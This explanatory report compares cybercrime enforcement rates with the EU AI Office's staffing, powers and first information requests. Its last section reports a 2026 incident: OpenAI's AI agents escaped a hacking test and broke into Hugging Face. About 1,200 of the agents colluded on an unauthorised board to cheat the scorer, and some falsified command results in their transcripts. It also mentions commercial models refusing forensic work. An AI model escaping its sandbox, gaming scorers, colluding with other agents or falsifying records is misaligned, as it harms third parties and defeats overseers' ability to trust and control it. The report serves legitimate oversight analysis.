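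The rate is also a poor guide to the probability of punishment in Becker's formula, at least for a career criminal. If each offence carried an independent 0.3% chance of arrest, someone who committed 1,000 offences would have a 95% chance of being arrested at least once. At 0.05% per offence, the chance would be 39%. In practice the chances aren't independent, and a careful hacker in a friendly country may face almost no risk of arrest however many systems he breaks into.

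### The latest figures

According to Mehta, the FBI stopped publishing its cybercrime arrests after 2015, which makes it hard to update Third Way's estimate. Complaints have more than tripled since 2016. IC3 received 1,008,597 in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), and reported losses rose 26% from the year before to $20.9 billion. Online fraud accounted for 45% of the complaints and 85% of the losses. The crimes that the FBI classes as cyber threats, such as data breaches, malware and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), made up about 1% of complaints, but they do more damage than the reported losses show. The 3,611 ransomware complaints came with $32 million of reported losses, a figure that normally leaves out lost business and repairs, and some victims report no loss.

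Prosecutions are the nearest substitute for arrests. In the year to September 2025, according to the US Department of Justice, federal prosecutors filed 203 cases that were mainly about computer fraud, against 409 defendants. Including cases where computer fraud was a secondary matter, the totals were 258 cases and 489 defendants. These numbers are far from complete, because state courts hear other cases and prosecutors charge many online criminals with ordinary fraud. Of the 204 defendants whose main computer fraud cases ended that year, 172 were sentenced and only one was acquitted. Prosecutors win most of the cases they bring, so the great majority of incidents must drop out before charges are filed.

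The British pattern is similar. RPC's *Hacking prosecutions fall for a further year despite the threat of cyber* (2018) counted 47 prosecutions under the Computer Misuse Act in 2017, down from 57 in 2016. The Register's *Guilty of hacking in the UK?* (2019) reported that the number rose to 65 in 2018, when nearly 90% ended in conviction. ITPro's *Less than 1% of computer hacking offences resulted in prosecution in 2019* put the 2019 figure at 57.

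In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025), the Solicitor General said that 197 offences under the Act reached a first hearing in the year to March 2025. The annual number has stayed between 179 and 232 since 2020. These more recent figures count offences, and one defendant can face several charges, so nobody can tell from them whether police are catching more hackers than in 2017. Some of the people convicted under the Act are police employees who misused police databases, and they are much easier to identify than an unknown hacker on another continent.

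The authorities recorded 55,576 computer misuse offences in the year to March 2025, 36% more than a year earlier, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*. A national bureau screens these reports and sent 2,202 to local forces. The forces closed 4,667 cases that year, including some older ones, and 61 ended in a charge or summons, compared with 147 the year before. The final figure will probably be somewhat higher, because London's Metropolitan Police had trouble submitting its results. Even so, 61 charges is about 0.1% of the offences recorded, whereas 7.3% of thefts led to a charge.

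These are the latest results for hacking. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) leaves out fraud and computer misuse because the police were moving to a new reporting system.

Recorded offences are a small part of the total. The Office for National Statistics estimated from its crime survey that people in England and Wales experienced about 686,000 computer misuse incidents in the year to September 2025, 61% fewer than in the year to March 2017. Incidents fell even though police charged very few people throughout that period, presumably more because security improved than because offenders feared arrest.

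### Where cases fail

Police never hear of most incidents. Mehta noted that companies fear lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and that individuals may see no chance of getting their money back. Hiring engineers wouldn't directly change this, though victims might report more if they expected reporting to help.

Many of the remaining cases fail because nobody can identify the offender. Hackers disguise their location and take payment in cryptocurrency. Of the 4,667 computer misuse cases that British forces closed, 3,190 (68%) ended without a suspect. A lack of skill could explain part of this, since a specialist who can trace cryptocurrency payments may find a lead that an untrained detective would miss. It could also explain some of the 96% of reports that the national bureau didn't send to local forces. The Home Office says the bureau screens out reports with no viable line of enquiry,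 but whether a lead looks viable depends partly on the skill of the person assessing it.

Police who want emails or server records from another country usually have to ask through their own government, which is slow. A 2013 review for President Obama estimated that requests to the United States took an average of about ten months, and the company holding the records may have deleted them by then. To speed this up, police need treaties, lawyers and clerks more than engineers.

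Even when investigators identify a suspect, he may live where they can't arrest him. Eoyang and colleagues opened their paper with SamSam, ransomware that had disabled many of Atlanta's city services, and wrote that whoever was behind it was still at large. About a month later, US prosecutors charged two men in Iran. The investigators had done the technical part of their job, but the United States has no extradition treaty with Iran.

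The US Department of Justice's *Countering State-Sponsored and Other Cybercrime* describes a case that clearly separates the effect of investigators' skill from the effect of defendants' location. Two men in New York conspired with two Russians to hack the taxi dispatch system at John F. Kennedy airport and sell drivers places at the front of the queue. The men in New York pleaded guilty and were sentenced to four and two years in prison. The department lists only charges for the Russians. Investigators had enough evidence to charge all four, so a lack of expertise can't explain the difference.

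British police data allow a rough estimate of what better forensics could achieve. Forces closed 587 computer misuse cases because of problems with the evidence, even though they had a suspect and the victim supported action. If better forensic work had led to a charge in every one of these cases, the number of charges would have risen about tenfold, from 61 to 648. That would be about 1.2% of recorded offences, still far below the charge rate for theft.

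The same data suggest that technical evidence is a particular weakness. For every computer misuse case that led to a charge, nearly ten failed in this way, compared with between two and three for fraud. Fraudsters also work online and from abroad, so the gap may well reflect how hard it is to gather and explain evidence of hacking. The gap was narrower a year earlier, at about five for computer misuse and fewer than three for fraud, and the missing London results may distort it.

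Enforcement also depends on priorities. The bureau referred 35% fewer computer misuse offences to forces, even though recorded offences rose by 36%. The Home Office links the fall to a new process for picking the reports with the best prospects of enforcement. Fraud referrals doubled under the same process, partly because of one very large case.

### Phones waiting in a queue

The best evidence of a skills shortage comes from digital forensics, the recovery and examination of data from phones, computers and other devices. *An inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital* (2022), by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found that more than 25,000 devices were waiting for examination. The better forces began work on a device within weeks, while others took up to 18 months. Forces had too few specialists to advise detectives on which devices to seize,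 and many of those specialists did this work as a second job. Too few officers had access to training.

A House of Lords committee reported in February 2026 that the backlog still exceeded 20,000 devices and had "barely improved for years", according to Wired-Gov. *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (Knowles, 2026) reports a law firm's analysis of official data, in which fraud and computer misuse offences rose by 88% over five years and specialist police staff by 31%. The average is now 448 offences per specialist, up from about 311 in 2020.

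These are real shortages, but the inspectors also found a good deal of bad management. Only two of the forces they visited had turned the national forensic strategy into a local plan. Some senior officers didn't know how much forensic work their force needed, and some forces missed available funding because they didn't know about it. Few forces shared expensive equipment, and detectives complained that prosecutors asked for unnecessary examinations. Differences between forces under the same national law also suggest that the backlog is avoidable. Computer Weekly found through freedom of information requests that 1,349 devices were waiting in Greater Manchester and 76 at the City of London Police, where none had waited more than a month. The City force is much smaller, so waiting time is the fairer comparison.

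The backlog covers every kind of crime, because almost every investigation now involves a phone, so it can't show how many hacking cases fail because no examiner was available. A delay doesn't necessarily end a case, although victims may lose patience and evidence may go stale. A lack of trained people probably explains a fair share of the cases that collapse after police have found a suspect. No one knows how many suspects police never find for the same reason, though finding those who live safely abroad would make little difference.

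### Takedowns

Police who can't arrest a hacker can still target the servers, websites and partners he depends on. Europol, the EU's police agency, opened its European Cybercrime Centre in 2013, and a Joint Cybercrime Action Taskforce followed in 2014. The taskforce brings together cyber officers from EU members and several other countries in The Hague, where they jointly choose targets and share leads in person. The centre also provides analysts and forensic support, which helps countries with few specialists, but national police have to make the arrests.

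Skilled investigators can achieve a lot in this way. In July 2022 the FBI got inside the network of Hive, a ransomware group, and for seven months secretly collected the keys that unlock victims' files. It gave them to more than 300 organisations under attack and estimated that this spared victims $130 million in ransoms. American, German and Dutch authorities took down Hive's servers in January 2023 without announcing any arrests. An agency with legal powers but no technical staff couldn't have done this.

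Companies often supply expertise that investigators lack. In two months of 2025, Microsoft identified about 394,000 Windows computers infected with Lumma, a program that steals passwords. Police forces have no comparable data on the world's computers. Microsoft then obtained a US court order against about 2,300 web addresses that Lumma used, while Europol and the US Justice Department acted against other parts of the network. Lumma's operators were active again within weeks.

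Criminal services often recover after police shut them down. In January 2021 police from eight countries took control of Emotet, a network of infected computers that spread other criminals' malware, but it was back by November. In December 2022 authorities seized dozens of websites that sold attacks to knock other sites offline. University of Cambridge researchers found that half of the sites returned, typically within a day, and that attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% for no more than six weeks. The returning sites lost 80–90% of their visitors, and that loss outlasted the fall in attacks.

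The operation against LockBit had more lasting effects. Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and other forces seized the ransomware group's servers in February 2024 and later named its alleged leader, a Russian. LockBit was back online within a week, but many of its criminal partners had left. It was still the seventh most reported ransomware variant in the FBI's 2025 figures. The FBI also identified 63 new variants that year, so criminals who lose one supplier can soon find another.

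Police can also do useful work without a takedown, by warning victims. In Operation Level Up, FBI staff look for victims of ongoing cryptocurrency investment scams and warn them before they send more money. The FBI says this has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024, although nobody can know exactly how much the victims would otherwise have sent. An enforcement rate based on arrests would not count this work.

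### Treaties for sharing evidence

Officers in a taskforce can exchange leads quickly, but a court usually needs evidence obtained through legal channels. The main treaty for obtaining it across borders is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which about 80 countries have joined. Members must outlaw hacking, be able to order a company to preserve data, and keep a contact point open day and night. They also agree to help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime. A protocol opened for signature in 2022 lets the authorities of one country directly ask a service provider in another for a customer's identity.

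Russia and China never joined the Budapest Convention. Russia pressed for a United Nations treaty instead, and the General Assembly adopted one in December 2024. It takes effect after 40 countries ratify it. Its members would share electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Human rights groups and technology companies have warned that governments could use the treaty to pursue critics and security researchers. The treaty may speed up requests between governments that want to help each other, but a government that protects hackers can probably find grounds to refuse, since both treaties let a country turn down requests that threaten its essential interests.

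Neither treaty would help the EU's AI Office much, because both are meant for criminal investigations, and a developer that breaks the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models faces an administrative fine. They would be more useful to a prosecutor pursuing someone who had used an AI model to attack a hospital.

### How far AI companies resemble hackers

A cybercrime arrest rate of 0.3% predicts almost nothing about how often a regulator of frontier AI developers would succeed, because most of the obstacles in cybercrime cases don't arise with these companies. There are few of them, and they have names, offices, bank accounts and employees who can testify. Even when an AI agent commits the intrusion, a known company may be behind it, as in the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. IC3 receives nearly 3,000 complaints a day, while a regulator might have a dozen new models a year to examine. The European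 Commission doesn't have to extradite anyone to fine a company that wants to keep selling in Europe.

An AI regulator knows who developed a model but may not know that the developer has broken a rule, whereas a ransomware victim knows at once that a crime has occurred but not who committed it. When the invented developer reported a score of 12% and left out the 55%, no visible damage revealed the omission. Expertise may matter more in AI regulation than in cybercrime, because without it a violation can go unnoticed. The nearest parallel in the British data is the group of cases in which police had a suspect and a victim willing to cooperate but not enough evidence. The parallel is loose, since few hackers can afford the lawyers and experts that a frontier developer would bring.

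Two of the old obstacles remain. A developer may keep an incident quiet for the same reasons that hacked companies do. And a developer with no staff, assets or customers in Europe could publish a model online and ignore any fine.

Like hackers, people who misuse AI models are numerous, often anonymous and often abroad, and many of them are hackers themselves. The FBI labelled 22,364 of its 2025 complaints, with losses of $893 million, as related to AI. The true number is probably higher, because victims don't always know when a voice on the phone is synthetic. If a law against misusing AI depends on catching offenders one at a time, its enforcement rate will probably be about as low as the rate for cybercrime.

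Police have a better chance of catching an offender who uses a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The developer can keep records of what each customer asked, close accounts and pass evidence to investigators, much as Microsoft did with Lumma. A rule that requires developers to watch for misuse is therefore more promising than a ban aimed at users alone. But an offender can also download an openly available model and run it at home, where no company keeps a record. To prove what he did with it, police would probably have to find him, seize his computer and wait for someone to examine it.

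## How many technical staff do AI regulators have, and what have they enforced?

A regulator of frontier AI already knows the companies, so its success depends largely on whether its staff can judge what those companies tell it. The EU's AI Office is the best test so far, because it has strong powers over frontier developers, and officials and journalists have counted its staff several times. In late July 2026, days before those powers took effect, the unit that examines the most advanced models had 36 people. By early December, the office had sent developers several rounds of questions but, as far as the public record shows, had not yet fined a developer, ordered changes to a model or used its power to test one.

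### How the AI Office uses its powers

The AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models, order changes and seek fines, but its "first tool of choice" is the technical compliance dialogue, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. In these dialogues, held since August 2025, its staff assess a developer's practices and press for improvements. The office may use its formal powers when dialogue isn't enough. Starting with dialogue suits a small team, because the office doesn't have to prove a breach if a developer agrees to fix the problem. But the dialogues leave little public evidence, so outsiders can't tell how much developers have changed.

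Developers also have to send the office some documents without being asked. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a developer must notify the office when it expects a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it also submits a framework that explains how it will find and reduce risks, and then a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later. The model can go on the market without the office's approval. The invented developer's 12% would appear in a report of this kind.

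The law limits the office in two ways that extra staff wouldn't change. Wilson Sonsini notes that models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. This matters less each month because developers replace their models so quickly. The Commission also has no police force, so according to Gardhouse and colleagues, it would need national authorities to apply any physical coercion if a company refused to cooperate at its European office.

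Meanwhile, the office's workload has grown. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, put it in charge of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and of systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it enforces the Act's bans on certain uses of AI and the rule that a chatbot must tell people they are talking to a machine. Another ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. These rules cover products that millions of people use, and anyone can now complain about them through the office's online tool. Engineers who handle these complaints have less time to spend on dangerous capabilities.

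### Counting the staff

Published figures for the office's size look inconsistent, mainly because some cover the whole office and others only the units that enforce the Act.

| Date | Whole office | Safety unit | Safety and compliance units together |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | more than 125 | | |
| November 2025 | 125 | | |
| By early June 2026 | more than 140 | over 40 | |
| Late July 2026 | | 36 | 71 |
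| During 2027, if the Commission fills all the planned posts | | | about 111 |

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the September 2025 figure and reports that the office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of that year, which would have brought it to about 160. Gardhouse and colleagues give the November figure. The following year, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office had therefore grown, but more slowly than planned.

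Only about half of these people enforce the Act. Some of the office's six units promote AI instead, such as the one for "AI for Societal Good". Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the compliance and safety units at 71 people combined, with about 40 more posts to come during 2027. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that 36 people work in the unit that evaluates models. This is presumably the safety unit, which would leave about 35 for compliance.

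Virkkunen's "over 40" for the safety unit is harder to reconcile with Stan's 36. A few people may have left between the two counts, or one count may include temporary staff or posts that were still empty. Either way, the unit has roughly 40 people. Virkkunen said, without giving an exact number, that most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which would mean at least 20 or so. A background in cybersecurity doesn't necessarily prepare someone to test whether a model can help build a biological weapon.

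This is close to the size of the invented unit of 40 people, whose 18 evaluators had barely enough time to fully test 12 new models and briefly check 36 updates a year. With the same share of evaluators, a unit of 36 would have 16 of them and 704 staff-weeks a year, slightly fewer than the 720 needed for that work. The real unit also holds the dialogues and reads developers' reports, which leaves it even less time for testing.

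However, a regulator doesn't have to test every model. Full tests of four of the 12 new models would take 192 staff-weeks, about a quarter of the evaluators' year. If the office chose the four at random and each later step succeeded nine times in ten, a developer that lied about its model would face a 20% chance of a penalty. That would deter the invented developer, which stops gaining from its lie at about 7%. If the evaluators were so poor at drawing out a model's abilities that they found the higher score only one time in twenty, the chance would fall to about 1%. Testing all 12 models would raise it to only 3%, so a larger team with the same low skill wouldn't deter the developer either.

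Christoph explains that the office can use its power to evaluate a model only when the information it has requested is insufficient, or when the Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk. Its staff could still pay for ordinary access to a model and run a short check.

Most outside proposals call for a much larger office. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200, nearly three times their size in July 2026. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The compliance and safety units would have about 111 people even with all the posts planned for 2027.

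Under the division of labour assumed above, a safety unit of 100 would have 45 evaluators and 1,980 staff-weeks a year. That is comfortably enough if a third of updates need a full test, but not if every update does. The experts' proposal therefore looks reasonable if the office plans to follow every frontier model closely, and generous if it plans only spot checks.

Gardhouse and colleagues also compare the office with METR, which employs 30 people and concentrates on the risks from AI agents, a subset of the risks the office must cover. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because METR spends much of its effort developing evaluation methods, which it publishes. The office can use many of these without repeating the research.

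### Why the posts are hard to fill

The Commission pays its engineers on the same scale as its policy officers. Gardhouse and colleagues collected the annual base salaries below, in thousands of US dollars. The AI Office figures are for senior technical roles, and the company figures are for their European offices.

| Employer | Technical roles | Policy roles | Legal roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52–109 | 52–109 | 52–109 |
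| UK AI Security Institute | 126–175 | 49–74 | 58–101 |
| METR | 200–340 | | |
| Leading AI companies | 241–422 | 199–290 | 199–290 |

A policy officer can earn more in Brussels than at the UK institute, and a lawyer about the same, but an engineer earns much less. The gap is smaller after tax, because EU staff pay very little tax. Even so, at least two of the office's staff moved to the UK institute in 2025, according to Transformer. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, told Transformer that the office's salaries would be considered good in almost any other sector.

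The office can also employ only EU citizens, and it faces pressure to balance the 27 nationalities among its staff. András Baneth, a consultant on EU careers, doubted that any written rule requires this balance and thought it was more likely an unspoken political wish. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that few Europeans have the right skills, and that many of those with the skills leave for the United States or settle in cities such as London and Paris. The UK institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs.

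Recruitment also takes months, and some candidates accept other offers while they wait. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the office still hadn't filled the post in September 2025, when it also lacked a head for its safety unit. By the time its powers took effect, more than a year and a half after applications closed, it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to the post.

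The new posts for 2027 are contract positions, which may be quicker to fill than permanent ones. But the Commission has at least five years to bring a case, so the engineer who ran the decisive test may have left before the developer's lawyers challenge it.

Santos and Hani distinguish three kinds of skills shortage, and the office suffers from all of them to some degree. The third, rules that make hiring costly or slow, seems the most important and the cheapest to relieve. The office attracted some excellent people despite these rules. The first member of its safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and others came from Google and the UK institute. The EU could raise pay for a few dozen engineers, or exempt them from the citizenship rule, without spending much. It has done neither, which suggests that part of the staffing problem is a lack of political will.

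### Budget and borrowed experts

Transformer reported a budget of €46.5 million for the office, citing the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. The UK institute started with £100 million. The hypothetical unit of 40 staff would cost less than $9 million a year, including $0.7 million to run the models, so money for ordinary tests is not the office's main shortage.

Secure computing may be a bigger problem. Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear plan for how the office will get the computing power it needs, and they warn against running sensitive tests on commercial cloud services. Machines secure enough to hold a developer's model weights are hard to borrow at short notice during a case. The UK institute, by comparison, has priority access to national supercomputers.

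The office buys some of the expertise it can't recruit. The European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and one part of the contract covers the safety and security of AI agents. FAR.AI is also developing manipulation tests for the office's consortium. Contractors aren't subject to the pay scale or the citizenship rule, and they can start sooner than permanent employees. The office still needs staff who can tell them what to test and recognise a poor result, so a regulator can't outsource all of its engineering.

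The office can also consult the Scientific Panel, whose 60 independent experts first met shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Its members can raise alerts and, if the office appoints them, evaluate a model. The panel has more members than the office's safety unit has staff, but its role is advisory, and it can't replace full-time staff who spend weeks attacking a model's safeguards.

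The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also helps. Anthropic had offered it access to Claude Mythos Preview by June 2026, two months before the Commission could compel developers to give access. The offer was voluntary, and ENISA's help covers only cybersecurity risks.

### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Euractiv's 26 August interview with Virkkunen, *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, places the requests in the same week. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) did not report them until 1 September, which may explain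 why some accounts give a later date.

Reports also differ on who received the requests. Boursorama reported that dozens of companies did, and Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* put the number at more than 30. Virkkunen explained in the interview that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, while some of the most advanced developers received questions about safety. She didn't name these developers or say how many there were, and some companies may have received both sets. She added that the office hadn't written to some developers because it had already been in close contact with them for months. A developer that received no request may therefore have been very cooperative or just well known to the office.

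The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. Anyone can check online whether a company has published a summary. The safety questions are more demanding. The office asked how developers protect their models against theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. A lawyer could write most of these questions, but judging whether the answer about theft describes real protection requires a security engineer.

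The documents were titled "Simple request for information". Companies must answer, but one that doesn't risks a fine only after the Commission has sent a second request. Mätzler found the requests were not as simple as the title suggested, and took them as a sign that the office now expects developers to have their paperwork ready.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could, in extreme cases, recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over particular incidents. In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the first enforcement test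 of the rules. By 6 December it was still assessing the replies, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that formal investigations might open that month or in January.

### Early progress or weak enforcement?

The Commission considers the Act "fully enforced". A more modest defence is that four months is very little time, and that the larger Digital Services Act team also imposed no fines in its first year. In May 2026 Christoph urged the office to send early requests to everyone who had signed the Code of Practice, so that questions from the regulator would become routine rather than depend on something going wrong. The office did part of this within three weeks. It also asked about matters central to the safety rules, such as theft and outside testing.

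In November 2026, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA sent EU leaders an open letter asking the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

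Voss's call for 200 people also supports this side of the argument, although he made it long before the office had any powers. The critics are not entirely independent of one another. Pour Demain wrote one of the staffing proposals and signed the letter, and *Regulating AI Agents* has three authors, two of whom work for The Future Society.

Their point about verification is stronger than any complaint about speed. When the office requests information, it gets another statement from the developer. If that statement is false, the office is no better off until someone tests it. The hypothetical developer could answer every question it received in August without mentioning the 55%. Companies also have little reason to fear punishment from an office that has never publicly tested a model.

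It is less clear that a shortage of engineers explains the lack of tests. The office chose to begin with dialogue, it had held its powers for only four months, and the summer's incidents took up much of its attention. If the office fills the posts planned for 2027 and then starts to evaluate models, a lack of expertise was probably the main obstacle. If it has 111 people in the two units and still only sends letters, the obstacle is more likely the law or the Commission's unwillingness to confront the companies.

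### National authorities in Europe

The national authorities that enforce the Act's rules for most AI systems will also need engineers, and they recruit from the same small pool as the European Commission. The Commission has said that effective enforcement depends on member states giving these authorities adequate resources.

A German draft law of September 2025 proposed 100 full-time posts for the national body, more than the AI Office had in its two enforcement units in summer 2026. Not all of these staff would investigate companies, since such bodies must also advise businesses and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI systems under official supervision. Most of the work was also still to come, as the Omnibus later postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

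Ireland has divided the task among 15 authorities, according to The Irish Times (2026). A body that already supervises banks or medical devices knows the industry, but each body also needs somebody who understands AI. If each hired three engineers, Ireland would need 45, more than the AI Office has in its entire safety unit. A shared team of a few engineers might serve the authorities better, because most will rarely have a technical case.

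Sandboxes put further strain on staff. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, identified building capacity as one of the main challenges for member states, and noted that regulators must promote innovation and advise companies as well as police them. Earlier sandboxes for financial technology took a great deal of staff time and helped only the few firms that took part. An authority with two or three AI specialists could easily spend most of their time running a sandbox. The specialists would learn how companies build and test their systems, but they wouldn't be looking for breaches.

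### California, New York and South Korea

California and New York rely mainly on lawyers to enforce their frontier AI laws. In California, the attorney general can sue developers, and the state's emergency services office receives reports of serious incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, so the state has not yet enforced it. The state's attorney general will bring cases, and a new office within its financial regulator will oversee developers. Gardhouse and colleagues note that both laws target large developers instead of classifying models by risk, which means officials don't have to classify each model, but capable agents from smaller companies are left out.

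How well an attorney general's office can enforce such a law depends on how many engineers it can put on an AI case, including outside experts hired for a trial. Total headcount is a poor measure of this, because an office may employ hundreds of lawyers and hardly anyone who can test a model. An office that brings one AI case every two years may do better to hire experts each time than to keep a permanent team, provided it has at least one person who can tell when a case is worth bringing.

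However, hiring engineers can't make up for a small penalty. California's law caps the fine at $1 million per violation. The hypothetical developer, which stood to gain €20 million from its false report, would profit even if the state were certain to catch it, unless the court counted many separate violations or the scandal drove customers away.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 under the Ministry of Science and ICT. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Japan's law has no penalties for private companies. Even if excellent evaluators caught a developer lying, neither country could fine it enough to make the lie unprofitable.

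## What happened when authorities investigated the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face?

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of its AI agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's internal systems between 11 and 13 July, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to do it.

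The break-in should have been fairly easy to investigate. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had detailed logs and admitted its part eight days after the intrusion ended. The authorities still took weeks or months to put formal questions to the company, and much of the information they are known to have used came from documents that companies chose to publish.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the intrusion ended |
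|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, which it has already reported to law enforcement | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its own agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face | 7 |
| By 4 August | Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to keep its records | 22 |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena | 42 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | 44 |
| By 9 October | The European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks | 88 |
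| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 126 |

### How the two companies worked it out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with help from a language model that sorts its security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model powered it or who was running it.

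Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the records with leading commercial models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Police who rely on commercial models could run into the same filters, so an investigative unit needs either special access from a developer or enough chips to run a good open model, and it should arrange this before an incident.

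OpenAI had missed several warnings. Its technical report of 26 August gives the dates. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents in a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service, so they took it offline and made repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the open internet the next day.

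On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data. Another alarm followed on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face told them it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

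CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* carried a less flattering account from Reuters that month. Reuters's sources said that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the hack. An OpenAI spokeswoman alleged "several inaccuracies" but wouldn't specify them. OpenAI's own report later dated the discovery to 20 July, which supports Reuters on the main point. OpenAI says a security alarm prompted the discovery, while Reuters could not establish why staff had looked at the logs.

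Up to this point, a shortage of government engineers can't have made much difference. No authority is known to have been able to see OpenAI's tests, so even excellent officials would have missed the warnings of 27 June and 5 July. The identification came from comparing two companies' records. The FBI might have made it from Hugging Face's records alone, since they contained the name of OpenAI's server, but it is not known whether the FBI tried.

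### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR carried out the fullest outside investigation, working with Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and access to some of its staff.

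According to a summary of the findings by Redwood's Greenblatt (2026), the third investigator, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, they most often explained this as a way to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. An unreleased internal model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

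The agents had also experimented with falsifying evidence. In more than 7% of the transcripts, the recorded result of a command was deliberately false. The investigators saw only obvious tests and found no sign that agents had managed to alter the original transcripts. But because the agents had tried to edit records that the case depends on, a court would want proof that the originals were unaltered, and producing it requires forensic engineers.

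This kind of investigation also needs a lot of compute. Three people working eight-hour days for six days would have less than seven minutes per transcript, so the team relied on AI to read most of the material. OpenAI supplied the tokens the team used, which were worth about $400,000 at list prices. That is more than half of the $720,000 that the hypothetical 40-person unit budgeted for running models each year. A government can afford this, but a regulator that budgets only for routine tests would have to find the money quickly.

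The team mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol for this reading, although that model had taken part in the attack. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked another AI agent to review the same episode, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem. Someone on the team still had to recognise that both answers were wrong. METR found no evidence that either AI had misled it on purpose.

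The team had the necessary skill, but OpenAI controlled what it could investigate. The agreement covered the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, but excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the company's own response. The investigators also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

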